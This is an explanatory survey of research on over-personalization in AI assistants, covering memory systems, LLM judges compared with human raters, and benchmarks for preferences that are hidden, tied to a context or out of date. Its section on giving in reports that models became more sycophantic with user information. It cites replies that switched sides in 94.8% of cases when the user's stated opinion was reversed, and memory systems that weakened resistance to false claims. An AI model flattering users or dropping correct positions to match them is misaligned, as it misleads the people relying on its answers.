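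The researchers expected an "over-personalization tax" as models got better at using personal information, especially with a memory. Giving models short memory notes instead of the entire raw history lowered GPT-5.5's average on the three tasks from 75.4 to 71.0 but raised Gemini's from 57.0 to 69.9. During sensitive events, Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of cases with the full history and 6.5% with notes. These results don't contradict OP-Bench, which compared memory with having no user information at all.

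The researchers think that raw posts about sensitive events are especially distracting for Gemini. Adding 40 such posts to the notes lowered Gemini's score by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5. But removing the sensitive events from the full history raised GPT-5.5's score by 5.6 points and Gemini's by only 2.0. Gemini's notes weren't unusually discreet either. When the two models swapped notes, Gemini's restraint improved and GPT-5.5's got worse, though the paper gives two different sets of figures for how much.

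In some tasks, the user requests nothing and the assistant has to decide whether to send a message. When there was no reason to send one, GPT-5.5 scored 43 to 48 for staying silent, while the Gemini and Claude models scored 79 to 89. No model scored above 12.5 when it had to warn the user of a likely mistake, such as looking for a train to an airport in one city when their flight leaves from another city. An assistant that never sent a message would score perfectly on staying silent but miss every warning.

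### Does knowing the user make a model give in?

User information made models more sycophantic on OP-Bench and in the factorial study. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports more mixed results. Nine models answered each question once without user information and once with a randomly chosen description of the user's demographics and personality, 100 to 150 words long. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two replies. The table shows how often it picked the personalized one, so 50% means no difference.

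| Which reply... | Personal advice | Moral judgment | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| validates the user's emotions more? | 66% | 64% | – |
| uses softer, less directive language? | 70% | 68% | – |
| accepts the user's framing more? | 27% | 51% | – |
| holds the user more responsible? | – | 50% | – |
| is more open to the user's view? | – | – | 70% |

The replies became warmer and more tentative in both advice and moral judgment. The moral cases came from people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the description did not change how much blame the models assigned. In advice, the personalized replies challenged the user's view of the problem more often. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalization makes a model more independent when it gives advice and less independent when it debates.

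Both halves of this conclusion have a weakness. In the advice test, a reply counts as a challenge if it redirects the user to a perspective they hadn't considered. The paper says the models did this by drawing on the user's traits, but those traits came from a random description unrelated to the person who wrote the question. OP-Bench might count some of the same replies as irrelevant. In the debate test, the judge's instructions define openness mainly by hedging words, questions and acknowledgments, which are features of tone that the paper otherwise tries to keep separate from a change of belief.

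A more direct test of changes in position used ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3-235B. A description of the opponent didn't make the defending model reverse its position more often. Reversals became more common only when the opponent also filled its rebuttals with personal experiences. The odds of a reversal were then roughly 2.4 times those with generic rebuttals. But the personal rebuttals contain different arguments from the generic ones, so the result mostly shows that personal stories persuade the model.

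Personal information did affect the tone of the debates. A sentence or two of demographic information made the reply to a disagreeing user more open in 84% of comparisons, while a text of similar length about Washington, D.C. had no effect.

Kelley and Riedl also report that on law and philosophy questions with a right answer, a description of the user made models no more likely to give in to someone who insisted on a wrong one. On OP-Bench, by contrast, every memory system cut GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false claims from 81 to between 38 and 44. The results probably differ because of what the models knew about the user. Kelley and Riedl's random descriptions contained no opinion for the model to agree with, while OP-Bench's false claims match the user's interests and values, like the engineer's claim about electric cars. In the factorial study, the profile states the user's opinion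 on the subject of the question, and 94.8% of replies switched sides when Wang and colleagues reversed that opinion.

### Which results recur?

Models used personal information needlessly in every test designed to detect this fault. The tests had different users, judges and researchers, so RPEval's result wasn't just a product of its labels. How often models do this is less clear, because the same model misapplied 86% of unsuitable preferences with one prompt and 13% with another, and several of the benchmarks consist of cases chosen to provoke the fault.

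Two other studies also found that a relevance check removed many needless mentions of the user but did much less about subtler effects. Hu and colleagues had a model filter the retrieved memories before answering, guided by worked examples. With GPT-4o-mini and Mem0, the score on unrelated questions rose from 48 to 89, but the score on false memories rose only from 22 to 27. (At least one worked example is also among the paper's sample test questions, which may have raised the scores slightly.) Such filters lowered recall on LoCoMo by up to 8.5 points. Wang and colleagues asked models to consider, before replying, whether the user information was necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's irrelevance score rose from 16 to 91, but its narrowing score rose only from 31 to 39.

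Other findings depend on the test's design. OP-Bench links sophisticated memory systems to overuse, but a written memory made Gemini 3.5 Flash more restrained. In BenchPreS, reasoning made overuse worse only when the prompt did not ask the model to be selective.

The factorial study's results also count against Feng and colleagues' claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Unlike RPEval, the study includes several sizes of the same model family. With a profile, the smallest Qwen3 model had an irrelevance score of 46.8 and the largest had 60.0, where higher is better. The larger of two Llama models also did better, scoring 45.5 to the smaller one's 40.1. Because the study's figures for individual models vary so much, this is only weak evidence that larger models do better, but it doesn't support the idea that they do worse.

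Newer models still overuse what they remember, at least on harder items. In *PersonaMem-v3*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 usually left personal details out of answers to general questions. But in PairPref, where the user's preference is always related to the question, even later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 mostly used it whether or not it applied.

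## Do people prefer personalized replies, and can automatic judges tell?

Tests for over-personalization mostly use invented users, and a language model usually scores the replies, both of which could distort the results. Many of the faults these tests count are harmless if people don't mind a needless reference to their hobbies. A high score for personalization also means little if LLM judges reward such references more than people do. Zhang, Liu and August compared models with people at three stages: extracting facts about a user from real conversations, choosing the facts that matter for a request, and writing the reply.

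### Profiles from real conversations

The researchers compared real conversations from WildChat with generated ones from PrefEval, PersonaLens and a similar dataset, CUPID. Llama-3.3-70B extracted attributes, which are lasting facts or preferences such as "user is a Java developer", and three crowdworkers judged whether each one made sense. The share of attributes they rejected or doubted was about 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for generated ones. So benchmarks with invented users make extracting attributes look easier than it is, at least for this model. The WildChat "users" are approximate, because the researchers grouped conversations by IP address, which several people can share.

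Many of the mistakes were easy to repair. A small classifier trained on the crowdworkers' verdicts caught 93% of the bad attributes, though about 40% of the attributes it flagged were fine. In a sample of 250, having the extracting model revise the flagged attributes raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

### People consider far fewer facts relevant

Next, the researchers paired each of 41 requests from a separate collection with four of the WildChat users. Three crowdworkers and five models then judged nearly 4,000 combinations of a request and an attribute, marking whether the attribute should affect the reply. Each crowdworker marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The table compares some of the models with the crowdworkers' majority vote.

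| Model | Share of relevant attributes it found | Share of its choices that people also considered relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the crowdworkers' labels | 67% | 61% |

One example paired a request for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory with the attribute that the user is creative. The untrained Qwen model marked the attribute as relevant because the answer could connect to creative processes. After training, its explanation was that the question called for a basic definition, which would be the same for anyone.

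The instructions, which defined an attribute as relevant if it would change the reply in any way, may account for part of the gap. Taken literally, that definition favors the models, since a creative person might well get a different example. People seem to have applied a stricter, common-sense standard.

The 20% is also not an estimate of how often stored facts matter in real use. The requests came from people other than the users, and the researchers kept only user-request pairs for which Llama labeled at least two attributes as possibly relevant.

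The models agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers did (average kappa 0.60 versus 0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. The models share the tendency to see too much as relevant, so a panel of several LLM judges would not cancel it out. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which studies how people informally test models, reports a similar pattern for prompts adapted to a particular user but describes that result as inconclusive. The sample was small and had been selected for high agreement.

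### A slight preference for personalized replies

In the last stage, the five models wrote replies using only attributes that most of the crowdworkers had considered relevant. The same three crowdworkers compared each personalized reply with a generic one, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic reply) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). They rated 54.6% of the personalized replies 3 or lower, which means no better than the generic ones. The average was 3.18, so personalization helped slightly overall, but it made replies by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

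These conditions favored personalization because the irrelevant attributes had already been removed, and the crowdworkers gave a separate rating for each attribute with that attribute in mind. An assistant that has to choose among everything it has stored would probably do worse.

But the raters were not the users themselves and had to imagine how a stranger with these attributes would react. A personal reference that seems presumptuous to a crowdworker might please the person it is meant for, or the other way round. The study therefore shows that outsiders see little benefit in these replies, but it doesn't show that users feel the same way. It also covers only 80 comparisons.

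The five models also rated the same pairs. The table gives their average ratings and the Spearman's rank correlation between each model's ratings and the crowdworkers' average (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship).

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
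| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

The paper's text describes the proprietary models as the better judges, but Llama, an open model, ranks first in the paper's table. Llama also gave by far the most generous scores. A judge can therefore rank replies about as well as any other and still greatly overstate how much personalization improves them.

The crowdworkers' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33, so the better judges, with correlations below 0.4, followed the average rating about as closely as one person followed another. This comparison slightly favors the judges, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than a single rating. The researchers also trained reward models on the human ratings, but these did no better, with correlations of about 0.3.

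### Rewarding the mention of a preference

The ratings may be high partly because some judges reward replies for naming an attribute, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", even if the rest of the reply is generic. To test this, Zhang, Liu and August compared each judge's ratings of replies that mention an attribute with its ratings of replies that don't. People's ratings differed by only 0.03 points. Several open models rated replies with a mention higher, GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. Claude mentioned attributes in only 5% of its own replies.

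Across the five models, those that mentioned attributes most often when writing replies also tended to reward mentions most when judging them, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is suggestive, but five models is a very small sample. The two rankings differ by one swap of neighbors. Of the 120 ways to order five models, five match at least this well, so chance would produce such a match about 4% of the time, or 8% counting equally strong results in the opposite direction. If the pattern is real, a model judging its own replies would tend to favor how often it mentions attributes.

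Judges may even reward personalization that has no basis at all. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told Qwen-3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. An LLM judge of personalization gave these replies 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary replies. (The paper describes the scale as running from 1 to 10, which can't be quite right for a score of 0.81.)

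Their remedy is to have the judge rate narrow traits of style, such as how persuasive a reply is, and to assign the users' tastes at random. In one run of the benchmark, users who write enthusiastically prefer persuasive replies, and in another they might prefer the opposite. The score of a reply is

score = Σ *t*ⱼ × *J*ⱼ

where *J*ⱼ is the judge's rating for trait *j* and *t*ⱼ is the user's taste for that trait, which is positive if the user likes it and negative if not. If the judge rates every reply as too persuasive, this raises the score for half of the users and lowers it for the other half. Because *t*ⱼ averages zero over many runs, a model that knows nothing about its users also averages zero, whatever the judge's biases. Only a model that learns the users' tastes from their conversations can do better.

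This method removes a judge's general preferences from the score, but it works only because the tastes are arbitrary. The benchmark can show whether a system picks up a pattern in its users' tastes, but not whether real people like the result.

### Strangers and the users themselves

Researchers first tested judges of this kind against people's own choices in 2024. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave models a description of a real person and asked them to predict which of two answers that person had preferred or given. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

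Scores varied widely around that average. GPT-4 got 95% on a dataset where the right answer more or less restates the description, and 59% on reactions to sad news stories. On PRISM, a dataset of people from 75 countries comparing chatbot replies, it got 73% both with the full description and with only the person's religion. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two replies was often plainly better, whoever was reading. A judge can therefore match individual users' choices well while barely using their descriptions. On opinion surveys, where neither answer is better in itself, GPT-4 got 63% with the full description and 59% with only the religion.

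People who don't know the user are not much better at this. For 300 of the survey questions, three crowdworkers read the same descriptions, and their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The researchers blame the descriptions, which often lack the relevant facts. For example, it is hard to guess someone's favorite drink from knowing that they are a doctor.

GPT-4's ratings of its own certainty, from 1 to 100, gave some indication of when the description was too thin. When it rated its certainty high, it was right 91% of the time on PRISM and 80% on the surveys. But only about one in eight of its ratings on PRISM and one in six on the surveys were that high.

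In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), Balepur, Hamada and colleagues built a tool that writes personalized reports on the scientific literature, and had users judge the results themselves. The tool inferred a profile of each user from papers they had chosen, suggested ways to tailor the report, and then wrote it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists reviewed the results for their own questions and were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. Of the suggestions they disliked, 44% were too narrow, which was the most common fault, and 24% strayed from what the user had asked.

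Before the interviews, the researchers had run the usual automatic tests with simulated users. An LLM judge given a profile preferred the personalized suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of cases. Five students who tried an early version liked both kinds about equally. But all five preferred the finished personalized report to a generic one, so people can value personalization that a user has helped to steer.

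The researchers then tested whether four LLM judges could predict which results the 21 users had disliked. For every disliked result, the test included two that the same user had liked, so a program that always answered "liked" would be right about two thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that, even when given examples and definitions of the faults.

### Does the judge know the user?

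*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) varied the user information given to both the assistant and the judge. Its 1,000 test cases come from conversations in which users of a Chinese assistant gave negative feedback. Each case has a profile with seven facts about the user: how they tend to rate replies, age group, phone price range, how much they use AI, stage of life, region and schooling. Unlike the profiles in most other benchmarks, these profiles contain no stated likes or dislikes.

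The judge is a model that the researchers trained on pairs of replies from the assistant's logs. In each pair, a user had asked for a new reply to the same message, and the researchers assumed that the new one was better. Seven assistants then answered every test case twice, once with the profile and once without. The judge compared these two replies both with and without the profile, so only the judge's access to the profile changed between comparisons. No user compared the replies, so the "preferences" are the judge's predictions.

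The judge preferred the personalized reply in 37.5% of comparisons without the profile and 45.2% with it. A scrambled profile produced 43% of that increase, so part of it came from having any profile at all.

The results varied far more between users than between tasks. This is how often the informed judge preferred the personalized reply:

| How the user rates replies | Personalized reply preferred |
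|---|---|
| Often, with both likes and dislikes | 62.8% |
| Mostly dislikes | 61.3% |
| Mostly likes | 43.9% |
| Hardly ever | 39.5% |
| Occasionally | 38.1% |

The last two groups make up about two thirds of the users and pull the average down. So the same replies fail when averaged over all users, come close to a tie if every group counts equally, and clearly succeed with users who often give both likes and dislikes.

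The figures are least certain for users who rarely give feedback. Hong and colleagues treated requests for a new reply as one signal of how much feedback a user gives, so these users contributed few of the pairs used to train the judge.

Length may also have affected the results. Six of the seven assistants wrote shorter replies when they had the profile, and the more they shortened them, the less the judge favored them (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven assistants). GPT-5.5, the exception, was the only assistant whose personalized replies won in every group. The shorter replies may have left out something useful, or the judge may favor longer replies. A bias toward longer replies would be a problem, because excessive length was among the most common complaints in these conversations.

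Personalization did better at the start of a conversation. The judge preferred the personalized reply in 50.2% of cases with no earlier messages and in 39.6% of cases after four or more turns. By then the conversation may already show enough about what the user wants.

The researchers also tested their judge on 800 pairs where a user's real choice was known. It picked the user's choice in 77% of pairs without the profile and 82% with it. The best of 18 general-purpose models reached 65% without the profile. Some of this advantage may come from the judge's training on the same kind of log data. The profile helped almost only when the replies differed in style. In those pairs, it improved all 19 judges, by 11 points on average.

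Ten human annotators averaged 83% on these pairs, apparently without seeing the profiles. This is well above the crowdworkers' 63% on opinion surveys, and it suggests that many of the rejected replies were bad for everyone. As with PRISM, high agreement with users' choices doesn't show that a judge can distinguish one user's preferences from another's.

### Can a judge tell too little from too much?

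Preference data can show that a judge picked the wrong reply, but not why. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests judges on replies built with known faults. The judge reads a conversation of about 27 turns, a final request and one reply, then labels the reply RIGHT if it uses the user's information appropriately, UNDER if it under-personalizes, or OVER if it over-personalizes.

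Each of the 403 scenarios has a good reply and a faulty one that differ in how they use the user's information. For every relevant fact, the researchers fixed its role in advance (Ignore, Support or Dominate, as in RPEval). The faults are of nine types:

| Family | Error | Example of a faulty reply |
|---|---|---|
| Under-personalization | Complete omission | Praises a gym's nutrition station for a child with a severe peanut allergy, without mentioning the allergy |
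| | Partial omission | Suggests gifts that work with Android, as requested, but cost more than the $80 limit |
| | Explicit violation | Urges a nurse with rotating shifts to commit to a structured program now |
| Over-personalization | Irrelevant use | Applies the user's rule against tribute bands to the choice of a restaurant |
| | Scope leakage | Answers a diner's question about cancellation by discussing her own policy as a holiday landlord |
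| | Unsupported inference | Plans a cheap birthday party because the user once skipped an expensive trip, though they have said that money is no concern |
| Misapplied information | Outdated use | Recommends only online courses after the user has agreed to mixed ones |
| | Over-dominance | Puts a mild preference for female doctors first in an urgent search for a dermatologist |
| | Underweighting | Mentions that the user must collect her daughter at 5:30, then suggests fitting in two or three other tasks |

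An error in the last family gives one fact too little influence and another too much, so either UNDER or OVER counts as correct.

Two graduate students judged the replies to 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions as the models. The table shows how often each judge recognized an error and how often each wrongly faulted a good reply (false alarms).

| Judge | Under-personalization | Over-personalization | Misapplied information | False alarms |
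|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |
| Always answers OVER | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is a baseline that does not use the reply. It recognizes 67.7% of the errors across all 403 scenarios, because OVER is an accepted answer in two of the three families. The best model in the table reaches 66.5%. Recognition rates therefore mean little without false-alarm rates. Kimi K2.5 finds more errors than GLM-5 partly because it flags more replies.

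People missed only two of the 36 cases of under-personalization, while the best model missed 13. But people missed almost half of the over-personalized replies, and two of the models did better. Perhaps a needless mention of a preference often seems harmless to people, which would fit the crowdworkers' indifference to such mentions. People are therefore an uncertain standard for over-personalization in particular.

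The comparison used only two human judges and may be missing a stronger automatic one. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but the public version of the paper leaves out its individual results. An audit of the same 100 scenarios found that 12 of the faulty replies didn't contain the intended error. The researchers corrected those 12, but some of the other 303 scenarios may still have this problem, so the results for the audited sample are more trustworthy than those for the whole benchmark.

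### Why the verdicts point the wrong way

The models often flagged a problem but got its direction backwards. They answered OVER in 26.6% of their judgments on under-personalized replies. The opposite mistake was much rarer.

The replies themselves cause some of the reversals. A reply that leaves out a preference has to put something in its place, and the substitute can look like information the assistant shouldn't have used. When the researchers removed every reply in which a human annotator saw this second fault, the rate of reversals fell only to 21.1%, so the fault explains a small part of them.

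For the rest, they read the explanations behind all 173 reversed verdicts. In every one, the judge cited something the user had really said but misjudged whether it applied, how far it extended or how much it should count. The case of the 5:30 pickup shows how this can happen, although both UNDER and OVER count as correct there. One judge may see that the reply gives the pickup too little weight and answer UNDER. Another may conclude from the suggestion to do several tasks that the assistant has carried over the user's habits from work, and answer OVER.

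The wording of the judge's instructions may have added to the confusion. They assign OVER to replies that actively apply wrong information, and a recommendation that contradicts a preference can seem to fit that description. Reversals were indeed most common for explicit violations (26.4% after the exclusions) and least common for complete omissions (14.3%), where the reply contains nothing to misread in this way.

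Marking the relevant turns in the conversation raised the judges' recognition by only 1.5 to 4 points. In a test on 50 scenarios, removing the turns that establish the applicable preference raised false alarms from 12% to 68%, because the judges no longer had the evidence that a good reply was good. Other prompts mainly changed how readily the judges flagged errors. When the judges had to list the evidence first, they found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

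A reversed verdict is worse than a missed error if developers act on it. If a judge labels a forgotten allergy as OVER, the obvious response is to make the assistant use its memory less.

### What judging errors do to a benchmark score

Suppose that a share *e* of an assistant's replies are faulty, and that the judge flags a share *d* of the faulty replies and a share *a* of the good ones. The benchmark then reports a fault rate of

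*a* + *e* × (*d* − *a*)

With *d* = 70% and *a* = 20%, an assistant with 10% faulty replies gets a reported rate of 25%, and one with 30% gets 35%. Both reported rates are wrong, and the difference between the assistants shrinks from 20 points to 10, but the better assistant still has the lower rate.

The ranking can be wrong if the judge catches some kinds of fault more often than others. In an invented example, a judge with the same 20% false-alarm rate catches 70% of omissions but only 40% of needless mentions. An assistant with 20% faulty replies, all omissions, gets a reported rate of 30%. Another with 30% faulty replies, all needless mentions, gets 26% and ranks higher despite having more faulty replies. The experiments on mentions suggest that this could happen with some judges, and that a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.6 might err in the other direction.

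The consistency criterion is easier to judge because the benchmark supplies the preference, and PrefEval's judge agreed closely with people. The risk is greater for scales like RealPref's, which give credit for building on the preference. If the judge also favors visible personalization, its bias and the scoring rule both raise the scores of visibly personalized replies. LLM judges of persona consistency may have a similar weakness when they rate how well a reply expresses a character, but these experiments tested only information about users.

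Under the intent criterion, RPEval and BenchPreS have people decide whether a preference should matter, and the judge only checks whether the reply follows that decision. Feng and colleagues therefore avoid much of the difficulty that PersEvalBench exposes. A judge that made this decision itself might have the same fault as the assistants under test, since models label two to three times as many attributes relevant as people do.

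Comparing two replies is more reliable than scoring each separately. When the judge models in PersEvalBench saw the good and the faulty reply together, they picked the good one 89% of the time. When they rated each reply separately from 1 to 5, the good one scored higher in only 63% of pairs, and nearly all the rest were ties. A comparison can rank two assistants, but it doesn't show how often either one misuses a preference, or whether it relies on preferences too much or too little.

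## How can a benchmark establish what the user wants?

Conversations rarely record what the user wants, so a benchmark needs another source for it. RPEval used annotators' labels. Other researchers asked strangers, or judges given a user profile, which reply was better. Researchers can also invent a user and decide in advance what that user wants, or use records of what real people bought or bet on.

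Whatever the source, a benchmark may still reward a model for always or never applying what it knows about the user.

### Preferences the model has to ask for

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives 21 models questions from ten existing tests, ranging from competition mathematics to everyday social situations. A simulated user has hidden preferences about how the model should explain the answer. For example, a patient with little medical knowledge may want plain words and some empathy, while someone else with the same question may want the technical terms. The model has up to five turns to discover these preferences, and the simulated user answers its questions truthfully but volunteers nothing.

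Each preference *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. A language model grades the final reply on each preference, with 5 as the top grade *g*ⱼ:

alignment = Σ *w*ⱼ × *g*ⱼ

If plain language has a weight of 0.7 and empathy 0.3, a reply with grades of 4 and 2 scores 3.4.

The researchers ran every model in three conditions. At baseline it sees only the question. In the discovery condition it has instructions to ask about the user's preferences first, and in the oracle condition it receives the full list. The main score places discovery between the other two:

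normalized alignment = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

With a baseline of 3.0 and an oracle score of 4.0, the reply above would get 40. A negative score means the model would have done better to answer without asking.

The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%). Eleven of these scores were within three points of zero and may be noise, but OpenAI's o3 scored −50 on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Asking helped more often than not, and five models improved on all ten tests, including the fairly old Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, but no combination scored above 40.3.

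Models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to have better alignment (a correlation of 0.45). But when Li and colleagues made models ask a fixed number of questions, longer conversations improved alignment on social reasoning and reduced it on mathematics and science.

The models also got fewer of the underlying questions right. Accuracy fell from 65.2% at baseline to 61.8% with the preferences supplied and 60.1% after the models asked about them, so most of the loss came from having preferences to follow, not from the conversation. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, accuracy dropped by 12.1%. But AIME also had the highest average normalized alignment of any test, about 12 over the 21 models.

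In PrefDisco, a language model decides which preferences matter for a question. Three people checked its choices on 20 scenarios. They agreed moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.46), and the model's choices matched their majority vote only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the hidden profile contains only preferences that are supposed to matter, the model being tested can't lower its alignment score by applying every preference it discovers. PrefDisco states that it doesn't study over-personalization.

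### Ten chances to pass

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) also hides preferences in a simulated user. The user has one to three hidden preferences and makes a request, such as for restaurant tips in Mumbai. The assistant asks one question per turn and drafts a complete reply after each answer. A judge then checks whether the draft satisfies every preference. The conversation ends when a draft passes, or as a failure after ten turns.

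With three hidden preferences, the four assistants succeeded in 87% to 93% of medical conversations but only 17% to 50% of shopping conversations.

Stopping at the first success inflates these rates. If each draft had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, ten drafts would give a 65% chance of success. Real drafts resemble one another, so the effect is probably smaller. But Mistral 7B's result looks suspicious, because it succeeded in 93% of the medical conversations with three preferences, and its successes took fewer than two questions on average. Either the user revealed several preferences at once, or the judge passed drafts before the user had revealed all three. Three Claude models reviewed the judge, GPT-4o, and rated it as having followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

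The experiment has no condition in which the assistant answers without asking questions, so it doesn't measure how much the questions helped. A more forthcoming user clearly helped. In a summarization task, two assistants succeeded 64% to 80% of the time with a user who only answered questions, and 80% to 100% of the time with one who could comment on the drafts.

As in PrefDisco, every hidden preference counts, so applying all of them is always right. The items come from PrefEval's code, so a model that never applies any preference should usually fail, unless the judge is lenient.

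### What the simulated user invents and gives away

The user in the Mumbai example has one preference, avoiding spicy food. When the assistants asked about cuisine, the simulator made up other preferences. The user told one assistant that it enjoyed Indian, Italian and Chinese food, told another that it wanted to explore the cooking of Maharashtra, and named butter chicken, biryani and paneer tikka to a third. The assistants were in effect serving different users, and the judge didn't consider the new preferences because it checks only the original one.

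A simulated user can also reveal too much. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audits a simulated user that was instructed to answer only the question asked, one detail at a time. With one trained assistant, 31% of the simulated user's answers contained at least two hidden details. The assistant had specifically asked for only 18% of the details it received, though nearly all the rest were on the topic of the question.

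*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) sets a stricter rule, under which the user reveals a detail only when the question matches keywords set in advance. This prevents leaks, but the user also withholds the detail when the assistant asks a sensible question that the designers didn't foresee. *AcCoRD* (2026) has rules for flexible preferences too. The user waits until the assistant reports trouble with the first choice before admitting that a second would be acceptable.

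Real users may not know what they prefer when asked. In *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, they could state a preference or first request examples or an explanation. Nobody stated all ten preferences outright. Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of cases and explanations in 75%.

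The researchers then built simulated shoppers who form a preference only after the assistant gives them the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had complete preferences from the start. When it instead had five turns to help one of these shoppers, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. If a simulated user can answer anything, an assistant can do well by asking as many questions as the rules allow, including ones a real person couldn't answer.

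### Preferences that belong to a context

A preference can be real and current but apply only in some situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and on computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier sessions and a new request. The request includes the context but not the preference, which the model has to work out from the user's feedback in the earlier sessions.

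A third of the histories are straightforward. In another third, the user has the opposite preference in a different context, and in the rest the user used to have the opposite preference in the same context.

For the main score, a language model splits the true preference and the model's guess into separate requirements and compares them. Suppose the true preference has three requirements and the guess has four, two of which are right. Precision is then 2/4 and recall is 2/3. (A partial match counts half.)

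The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 64.6%. With only the sessions containing the relevant preference, it reached 69.6% and 84.5%, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right context. The researchers read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that the model had taken the preference from the wrong context in 86% of them. Llama 3.1 405B made this mistake in 40% of its worst answers and more often ignored the history altogether.

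Most models did best when the preference had changed, which surprised the researchers. The relevant sessions tend to come late in these histories, and models seem to give more weight to recent sessions. Some of their success may therefore come from favoring the latest information rather than from recognizing that the preference changed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the preferences. Human annotators then checked that the earlier feedback revealed each preference and that the new request didn't, and the researchers revised about 9% of the histories. These checks make the answer possible to find, but they can't establish that a person with this history would want it. The context that matters is also rarely so clear in real requests.

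CUPID always includes a matching past preference, so a model that applies none of them fails. A model that applies all of them also does poorly, because it loses precision and will often contradict the right one. Since there is always a match, CUPID can't test whether a model recognizes that no past preference is relevant.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives even less credit for fixed habits. It tests preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should act without checking first. Some of these preferences differ between work and private life, and the assistant gets credit for those only if it chooses correctly in both, so always making the same choice scores zero on them.

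Keeping memory in a text file raised overall accuracy from 49.6% to 59.2% but lowered the paired score from 21.8% to 14.4%. In 26.9% of the pairs, the assistant carried the preference for one context into the other. When the researchers supplied the right setting, the paired score was 99.5%. The paired scores are rough because there are only 18 pairs, from four users. The researchers derived most of the users' wishes from transcripts of *The Office* and *The Big Bang Theory*.

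### Preferences that may no longer hold

An assistant should sometimes ask before using a preference. Suppose a user who normally books three-star hotels says they "might push the boat out a bit" for a reunion. The assistant can't tell whether the user still wants three stars, and any label of Ignore, Support or Dominate would be a guess.

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, built a benchmark around such cases. It has 250 invented users, five languages and 25,006 turns to score. At each turn a preference is established, uncertain or revised. To find out what an assistant should do in each state, the researchers showed people 500 dialogues and had three annotators per dialogue choose between replies. These are the shares of their choices:

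| What the reply does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers several options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Drops the old preference and adjusts | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

The benchmark accepts only the first kind of reply when a preference is established, any kind except the first when the preference has been revised, and any of the three middle kinds when it is uncertain. Accepting several answers makes sense because people almost all agreed on when not to act on a preference but disagreed about what to do instead.

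Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly acted on the old preference anyway. Doing so was the main strategy in 83% of their replies when the preference was established, 59% when it was uncertain and 52% when it was revised. The models were much better at recognizing a good reply than at writing one. When the preference was uncertain, they picked an acceptable reply from four options 82.4% of the time (guessing would give 50%) but wrote one only 36.9% of the time.

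Telling the models which preferences were established, uncertain or revised had almost no effect, although they carried out the right strategy 95% of the time when the prompt named it. In BenchPreS, by contrast, adding two sentences to the prompt stopped Gemini 3 Pro from misapplying most unsuitable preferences.

The overall score gives the three states equal weight, which favors caution. An assistant that always acts on the stored preference would get 33%, while one that always checks first would get 67%, more than every model tested except GPT-5.4, which scored 73% (the other seven scored lower). Always checking would annoy people whose preferences are clear, so the results for established preferences are needed to detect this problem.

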